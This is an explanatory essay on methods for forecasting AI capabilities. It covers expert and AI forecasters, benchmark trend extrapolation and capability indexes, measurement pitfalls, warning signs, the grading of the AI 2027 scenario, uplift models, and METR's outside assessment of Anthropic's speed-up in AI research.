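Suppose an expert with the median views gives AI a 90% chance of passing. By the same reasoning, the expert's forecast if AI fails must be 15.5%. Failure would leave the two forecasts about 11 points apart, hardly closer than before. The 25% and 90% are invented, but the example shows why organisers should ask forecasters how likely they think each result is and what they would believe after it.

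One person's change of mind can also move any of these medians, because with eight people the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers. Even if the eight were a random sample from a large group of experts, a 93% confidence interval for that group's median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. That range could be very wide, since on several questions the answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. The participants were not a random sample, and their written explanations suggest that some understood the definitions differently. The pilot is more useful as a demonstration of how to look for an informative test than as evidence about the chance of an acceleration.

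### Can AI do the forecasting?

An AI system could consider hundreds of possible tests at little cost, while eighteen people can consider only a few. AI forecasters typically search for news, have one or more language models estimate the probability, and combine the results. They have improved quickly. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

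This comparison has weaknesses. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a 2026 critique, the pseudonymous writer Dominus calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten the market price they were given, so a system could do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of these questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered mainly by looking up data. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but anyone can check the example.

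The Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 was a fairer contest, because ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the AI systems, which couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The AI team finished 1.25 points behind the human team, a difference small enough to be chance, compared with 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every AI system. The questions were about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat the best people on questions of this kind.

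Finding a test that would settle a dispute requires conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Researchers there expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they still trailed the best superforecasters, but had no up-to-date measurement. Questions about causes are harder still. If AI progress sped up after a system passed a month-long research test, the system might have given companies a new tool, or a large increase in computing power might have caused both the pass and the faster progress. To study whether AI can tell such cases apart, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on.

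These systems may be worst at forecasting AI progress itself. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one within months. One possible reason is the habit of expecting little change, which short geopolitical tournaments reward. Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo".

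## Can today's tests stand in for the missing one?

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on people's opinions can use abilities that researchers already measure to predict one they can't. This takes two steps. The first is to predict a score on an existing test from something the forecaster can project, such as the date or the computing power companies use for training. The second is to infer the unmeasured ability from that score. For example, a forecaster interested in research taste might plot models' scores on AI research engineering tasks against their release dates and extend the line to the level of a top human engineer. The forecaster would then have to argue that a system this good at engineering would also be good at choosing experiments.

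Dates predict scores only if whatever drove past progress continues at about the same rate. They stand in for bigger budgets, better chips and new methods, so a trend line based on dates will miss a change in any of these. The test must also keep measuring in the same way, and the forecaster has to choose a shape for the curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to time horizons that METR had described as exponential. They put the turning point in June 2025, but horizons have grown much faster since then.

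The link from score to ability holds only if the two rise together, and go on doing so at levels no system has reached yet. The forecaster also has to know which score is high enough. None of this is easy to check when the ability has no test, so the link often rests on judgement. Its uncertainty still belongs in the forecast. Imagine a forecaster who is 80% sure that AI will reach the chosen score by 2029, and who thinks a system with that score has a 50% chance of having good research taste. If there is also a 10% chance of good taste without the score, the overall probability is 42%:

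0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone who looked only at the trend line would have said something close to 80%.

### Many tests, one number

Benchmarks often saturate within a few years, so a trend on any single one is short. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one long scale. They gave each AI system a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, much as chess websites rate both players and puzzles. The expected score is then:

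score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Statisticians call this a latent-variable model because nobody observes C, D or α directly.

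To see how it works, take two of the paper's capability estimates, 1.77 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2.65 for its later GPT-5, and two invented benchmarks that both have a slope of 3:

| AI system | Easier benchmark (D = 2) | Harder benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (C = 1.77) | 33% | 2% |
| GPT-5 (C = 2.65) | 88% | 26% |

A new system that scores 50% on the harder benchmark must have a capability of 3. The formula then predicts a score of 95% on the easier one, even if nobody has run that test. This is how the model compares systems that have never taken the same benchmark.

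In practice, Ho and colleagues worked backwards from scores to capabilities, difficulties and slopes. They had 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems, covering only about a fifth of the possible pairs of system and benchmark, and used a computer to find the values that fitted those scores best. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so they had to fix the zero point by convention. Epoch AI, which produced the paper with researchers from Google DeepMind, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. On the ECI's scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

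Ho and colleagues found that the best systems gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. When they dropped some of the benchmarks at random, the rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of trials, so it didn't depend much on any one test. That is about 13 ECI points a year, since the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.84 of the paper's units. A straight line from GPT-5 in August 2025 would have reached about 166 by November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, about seven months ahead of the line.

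This comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to the statistical method itself. But Ho and colleagues calculated that a straight line drawn on this scale in September 2024 would also have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

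Ho and colleagues found that the index explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons, which are not part of the index. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%, so the index was a better proxy than most single tests. However, converting index scores into time horizons magnifies errors. In the paper's formula, an error of 0.3 units of capability, about half a year's progress, changes the predicted time horizon by a factor of three.

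An overall score also doesn't show what each system is good at. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164, so someone forecasting programming ability from the overall index would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity help with those subjects, but nobody can calculate a score for research taste without benchmarks that measure it.

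It is also hard to say what score would be high enough. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* describes an attempt to place levels of human skill on the same scale, and warns that data on human scores is sparse. A commenter objected that the comparisons clearly couldn't be right, because average people, skilled generalists and experts all still had jobs. Employment is a crude check, since employers can be slow to replace people, but the objection is fair to the extent that a job includes work that no benchmark in the index covers.

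### A forecast that has come due

One proxy forecast is old enough to compare with what happened. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks. An agent is an AI system that acts by itself over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. SWE-bench Verified, the best known of the three, consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests check whether the agent has fixed each one.

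Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores in two steps. They used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from an AI system's release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure. They found this more accurate than predicting the score directly from the release date. For the general measure, they tried both a statistical summary of scores on several benchmarks and a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems and choose the better one.

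To test these methods, they sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups, fitted the curves to the oldest group, and predicted the scores of the best models in the next. They then fitted the curves to the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. Predicting scores directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Adding the benchmark summary as an intermediate step cut this to 8.2 points, and using the Arena rating instead cut it to 9.5. But when they started from the computing power used in training rather than the date, adding the Arena rating raised the error from 11.9 points to 19.7.

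This backtest was easier than the real forecast because its six benchmarks were mostly question-and-answer tests, which don't require a model to act as an agent, and some of the periods it predicted were only two months long. The error figures are also uncertain because each group had so few leading models.

Pimpale and colleagues based their forecast on the Arena rating because nearly all leading models had one. They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with simple tools and 87% with the best publicly known agent software. The best software built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly doubled the share of problems it solved, from about 33% with the simple tools to 62%.

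The best score at the start of 2026 was about 81%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The 54% and 87% forecasts are for different setups, so they should not be read as a range that contains 81%. A record score is best compared with the 87% forecast, which was about 6 points too high. That error is smaller than was typical in the backtest, even though the forecast covered a longer period. Checking the 54% forecast would require running a model from January 2026 with the original simple tools.

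Pimpale and colleagues thought their forecast might be too conservative because their method took no account of reasoning models. Reasoning models did spread during 2025, but the record still fell short of the forecast. One possible reason is that they assumed a perfect score was achievable when fitting their curve. Ho and colleagues point out that many benchmarks contain faulty questions, so scores may level off before 100%.

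Some other forecasts were much less certain. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. RE-Bench is the closest of their three benchmarks to AI research, but an interval of nearly eight years is of little use for planning.

All of these are forecasts of test scores. The SWE-bench result is good evidence that a forecaster can predict scores on an existing benchmark about a year ahead. It doesn't show whether an agent that fixes 81% of the benchmark's bugs could maintain a large program for a month.

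### What the public record can support

Pimpale and colleagues used dates because companies had mostly stopped publishing how much compute they used. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale when trying to forecast AI milestones from public data. The data couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so Costa instead published an audit of the data, covering 62 AI systems and the evidence available up to 12 August 2026.

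The audit starts from an equation for where a score comes from. Slightly simplified, it is:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score, θ is the system's ability, and the function h represents a particular version of a benchmark. The score also depends on p, the prompts and tools given to the system; r, the computing resources it can use while working; j, the judge or scoring procedure; and ε, chance error. Costa uses the equation to list everything that can change a score while ability stays the same, not to calculate anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump from 33% to 62% came from p, and perhaps r, with no change in the model. If older results on a trend line come from simple tools and newer ones from better tools, part of the slope is due to the tools, and a date read off that line will probably be too early.

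The next problem is missing data. Forecasting time horizons from training compute requires systems for which both are known, and only 7 of Costa's 62 systems qualify. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon from METR. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon, but 19 have no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample from 2026.

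A forecast that AI will reach a given level once companies use ten times as much compute is based on seven systems, none of them among the latest. Companies decide what to disclose, so these seven aren't a random sample. A forecaster can get around the missing compute figures by using release dates, as Pimpale and colleagues did, but then can't tell how slower growth in compute would change the forecast date.

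Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Forecasts that seem to confirm each other may therefore share any flaw in METR's tasks or scoring. The share is this high partly because Costa's sample included the systems needed to compare compute with ability, and METR's results were the measure of ability. A broader collection of benchmark results would have a lower share from METR. But forecasts of autonomy rely heavily on METR, and very few other groups have timed people on long tasks.

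The most surprising result is that proportional differences between systems were larger on the new version of METR's time-horizon measure than on the old one. Seven systems have horizons from both the original tasks and the larger set of January 2026. If the new version had changed every horizon by the same percentage, a line fitted to the seven pairs of results on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A system with twice another's horizon on the old version typically had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one.

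Switching versions can move a forecast by months. Suppose a forecaster is waiting for horizons to become 64 times as long, which takes six doublings. If horizons double every six months on the old version, the wait is 36 months. On the new version, the same AI systems show a doubling about every five months, so the wait is about 30 months. The ends of Costa's confidence interval give waits of about 26 and 35 months. If the forecaster joins old results to new ones without adjusting them, the slope of the resulting line will be partly an effect of the switch.

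Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa calculates that a comparison this small can reliably detect a departure from a slope of 1 only if it is about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% departure would take around 31 systems. Costa therefore advises test makers to run a wide range of old systems on every new version. Anyone who publishes a dated forecast should also, in Costa's view, state the benchmark version, the tools and computing resources used, how many systems link the input to the score, and which results share a source.

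### Is every point worth the same?

Costa compared a second pair of tests, MMLU and a harder successor called MMLU-Pro, using six systems tested on both. The slope was 1.31 with the scores as plain percentages, 1.98 with their logarithms, and 0.98 with log-odds, a common scale for percentages. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the systems appear much more spread out on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU or about equally spread out on both.

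This is an instance of the problem Lewis raised, that AI ability has no scale with equal units. A capability index converts percentages into units, but Lewis argues that those units come from the S-shaped curve, which the researchers chose. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve makes the steps from 50% to 88% and from 88% to 98% equal, at two units of capability each. If capability rose in a straight line with the score instead, the first step would be nearly four times as large as the second. We can't tell from the data which is right, because when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted the scores just as well.

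The model also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, though it may be shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts this, and points out that without the assumption the model can establish only the order of the systems. Even a perfect unit of skill at answering test questions might not be a unit of the ability people care about. Vocabulary can be counted in words, but going from 2,000 words to 3,000 improves someone's command of a language far more than going from 30,000 to 31,000.

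Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are equal units of time, but Lewis shows that treating them as equal units of ability leads to an odd conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It also concedes that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points, which is most of Lewis's argument. A better reply to Lewis is that many forecasts don't need equal units. If the index has risen steadily for years, a forecaster can predict that it will continue to. And if systems above a certain score have reliably been able to do a particular job, the forecaster can predict when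 the next system will pass that score. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, since replacing the ECI scores with ranks gives a very similar chart.

This reply works for forecasts that stay close to the data. A straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so straight-line forecasts made on different scales give similar dates for milestones expected within the next year, but can differ by years for later ones. If no system has an ability yet, there is also no record of which test scores go with it.

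The reply doesn't work for claims about how fast ability itself is growing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Many new benchmarks for multi-step reasoning appeared around then, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate similar systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Steady progress could look like an acceleration if the tests became more sensitive to what the newest systems did well. METR's time horizons grew faster from 2024 too, but Lewis suspects a similar effect because METR also combined short, simple tasks with longer ones.

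When Ho and colleagues tried the method for spotting accelerations on simulated data with perfectly steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time. The speed-up in 2024 may well have been real, since reasoning models arrived that year and were clearly better at many tasks. But a forecaster who assumes that ability has grown twice as fast since then, and predicts an earlier date as a result, is relying on a feature of the scale that nobody has been able to verify.

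### Tests that a computer can mark

Existing tests are not a fair sample of what people want AI to do. Researchers build far more tests of tasks like mathematics and programming than of tasks like research planning, because it is easy to check a mathematics answer or run a program, while a research plan needs expert judges. Pimpale and colleagues chose their three benchmarks partly because they had "easily verifiable solutions". The ECI needs scores that run from 0 to 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that rank systems by how often people prefer their answers. Ho and colleagues combined benchmarks that include one on creative writing but none on persuading people or choosing research questions.

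AI systems are worse at work that is hard to grade, and the gap may be growing because companies have focused their training on work that a computer can check. If so, forecasters can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay. Suppose programming and research taste start at the same level, but programming improves twice as fast. If programming takes two years to reach a target, research taste takes four, so a forecast based on programming would be two years too early. For a target that programming takes four years to reach, the forecast would be four years too early.

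Ho and colleagues looked for a related bias by comparing systems' estimated capability on benchmarks that leading companies include in their announcements with their capability on benchmarks that companies don't mention. Capability was 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been chance. This is some reassurance that companies aren't just training for famous tests. But the result can't be extended to research taste or persuasion, because almost all the tests in both groups are marked automatically.

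The selection may matter less than it seems, because AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. A single number can therefore summarise a system's results across many benchmarks. When Pimpale and colleagues left one benchmark out of their summary and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was only about 7 percentage points. If research taste draws on the same general ability, it should improve as benchmark scores rise.

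However, all of this evidence comes from abilities that already have tests. A forecaster can run a harder check by hiding the benchmarks least like the others, such as those graded by people, and predicting their scores from mathematics and programming results. The error would probably be larger than 7 points, but it would better indicate how far off a forecast of research taste could be.

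## What can scenarios and warning signs add?

Some evidence about AI capabilities comes from outside tests. If researchers at a leading AI company stopped reviewing the experiments an AI system proposed before running them, a forecaster would learn something about the system's research taste without a benchmark. But people can read almost any news as confirming what they already believed. A forecaster therefore does best to choose a warning sign in advance, explain why it should appear before the capability does, and decide how much seeing it would change the forecast.

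### Choosing a sign

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a way to choose warning signs, which they called canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of danger. Experts first list milestones on the way to some large change, such as human-level AI. They then map the milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first should make the second more likely. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, since progress on them should make many other advances more likely.

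To try this out, Cremer and Whittlestone asked 25 experts, including machine-learning researchers, philosophers and a specialist in animal cognition, what the AI methods of the time could not do. They turned the answers into more than 30 milestones and found two candidate canaries. One was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. The other was "symbol-like representations", meaning that a system breaks its input into abstract parts that it can recombine.

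Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, so the result mainly illustrates the method. It also shows that a canary can fail if it lacks a precise definition, which it needs as much as the ability does. Symbol-like representations were supposed to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI systems have since become very good at both, but it is hard to say whether the canary came first, because Cremer and Whittlestone left designing tests for it to later work.

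Researchers now tend to name signs that are closer to their own work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers said what would considerably change their minds about whether AI could automate AI research. Coding ability came up eight times. Uplift, or how much faster or better people work with AI than without it, came up three times, and one participant would look for a tenfold uplift among AI researchers. Two participants would watch for companies keeping their best models to themselves to gain a research advantage.

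### How far should a sign move a forecast?

How much a warning sign should change a forecast depends on how many times more likely the sign is if the ability is coming than if it isn't. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. For example, a forecaster might give AI a 20% chance of having good research taste by the end of 2028. The warning sign is that a leading company runs most AI-proposed experiments without human review by the end of 2027. The forecaster gives this a 60% chance if the ability is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't, perhaps because a company in a hurry might skip the reviews anyway. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 15 = 4.

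The update is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, so:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 0.25 × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance. If the sign hasn't appeared by the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio is 40 / 85, and the forecast should fall to about 11%. Forecasters often forget to lower their forecast when a sign doesn't appear. They also tend to underestimate false alarms. If hurried companies would skip the reviews half the time even when the AI had poor taste, the ratio would be only 1.2, and seeing the sign would raise the forecast from 20% to 23%.

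### Writing the future one year at a time

A scenario can suggest warning signs that nobody would have thought of in the abstract. Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued year by year to 2026.

Much of Kokotajlo's story came true. He predicted chatbots that people would pay to use, AI models costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a shift by 2025 from making models bigger to making them run longer before answering. He also discussed what he got wrong in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. American controls on chip exports came in 2022, two years earlier than in the story. AI became good at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025,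 and that work had little to do with how companies later built AI agents. Chip factories took longer to build than he had expected, and the flood of AI propaganda in the story mostly didn't happen. He couldn't judge exactly how wrong he had been about the factories because his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative".

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, sums up the record as "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. That is generous, and the example also suffers from selection bias. People still discuss this scenario because so much of it came true, while stories from 2021 that went wrong have fewer readers. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair way to compare two forecasters, but one success can't show how reliable the method is.

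Kokotajlo calls scenarios a complement to ordinary forecasting. A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true. He finds writing them useful because it exposes gaps. Sometimes each step makes sense and a future that had seemed absurd becomes plausible, and sometimes he finds a gap in the plot that he can't fix. He also thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings only because his story had reached a year in which millions of people would be asking them about it.

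A scenario has to put each event in some year, and readers may mistake that year for the author's median forecast. Kokotajlo first posted the 2021 scenario as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, a title that made this mistake more likely. He later explained that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, although his median at the time was around 2029. He had chosen the most plausible next step for each year, so the result was closer to a mode (the single most likely outcome) than to a median.

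A forecast's most likely year and its median can be years apart because many forecasts of AI dates have a long tail. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, and 90% by October 2070. In a forecast of this shape, the most likely single year almost certainly falls before the median. *AI 2027* had the same ambiguity from the start, and Astral Codex Ten's essay was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

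### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many more numbers than the 2021 scenario, which allowed stricter grading. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares its quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and expresses the result as a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that AI companies would reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that level only in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, which is a pace of about a third.

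In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 rather than 85%. By July, a preliminary analysis of newer data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

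In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. With a multiplier of 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect the pace to hold, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. Adjusting for this with their own model moved the February dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

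The 65% is less solid than it looks because it depends on how the predictions were averaged and graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method, whereas averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explain why they prefer the first approach, but the choice makes as much difference as the later revision did. One prediction had two grades. METR's time horizons were moving at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory that the authors had meant to publish, and at 0.66 times the pace of the one they published, which contained an error. The grade for uplift fell largely because they had lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025.

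Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of their scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, but the wording of these predictions left a lot of room for interpretation. The scenario had coding agents taking instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams and making substantial changes on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't think there had been especially heavy use in Slack or Teams, but they considered "the spirit of the prediction" correct because people were using agents more autonomously. That reading is reasonable, but a critic could just as reasonably call the prediction half wrong. It is also hard to say what would have counted against a sentence like "AIs function more like employees". It would be better for outsiders to agree on what counts as a miss before anyone looks at the results.

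### Extrapolating uplift

Uplift is a sign that forecasters can also treat as a trend. An uplift of 1 means that people work no faster with AI than without it, so the AI's contribution is uplift minus 1. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 makes people only 9% faster but doubles the AI's contribution. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used a simple model in which this contribution grows exponentially until it is large enough for an Automated Coder:

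months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. On these estimates, the AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The choice of target has little effect on the wait. If current uplift is 2 and the doubling time is five months, reaching an uplift of 20 takes 21 months, and raising the target to 32 adds less than four months. Shortening the doubling time to three and a half months cuts the 21-month wait to 15, while lowering current uplift to 1.2 extends it to 33.

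Those two inputs are hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported a typical coding uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR trial found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

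People may not mean the same thing by a fourfold uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict reading, under which AI would be as valuable to the company as having staff who could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Its author thought this very unlikely to be true of Anthropic, but promised in the title to "radically shorten" timelines if it were. This is a good use of a warning sign because the author committed to an update before knowing whether it would be needed.

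The doubling time comes mainly from the same kind of survey. Reported coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the AI's contribution grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because the new model Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly to give weight to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still right if employees always exaggerate the AI's contribution by the same factor, but it is too short if they exaggerated more as the models improved.

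### An outside look at Anthropic

METR tried to avoid this reliance on what companies report about themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to an investigation inside Anthropic, which lasted 11 weeks and ended on 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

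METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

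Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger uplift for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Better software is only one source of progress, and more computing power is another. If software had supplied 60% of past progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to become about 2.7 times as fast to double the total:

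0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 ≈ 2

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't give them more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about 7 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The 60% is an illustration, but Cotra's own assumptions give similar results. Anthropic staff had informally reported an uplift of about 12, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match.

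The match is weaker support than it seems because squaring magnifies any error. If progress had sped up by 1.3 instead of 2, the same calculation would give a labour speed-up of about 2.3 before the adjustment for harder discoveries.

Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's key evidence to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. Readers of a public version can also miss smaller differences. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in the private version of the same document that the overall speed-up plausibly exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe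 from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change.

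The 1.7 speed-up factor they had inferred from METR's figures put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. One way to get this factor is to take 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. At the bottom of METR's plausible range, the same calculation gives only 1.2, which is much less surprising. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

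Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that had a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, and simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The February date deserves little weight because it comes from outliers in a model that had made such a large speed-up very unlikely. Those simulations may be right, but the model may also be wrong in a way that filtering can't correct.

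How far a forecaster outside the company should follow them depends partly on trust in METR. Some trust is justified. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, so it was evidently willing to criticise the company. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

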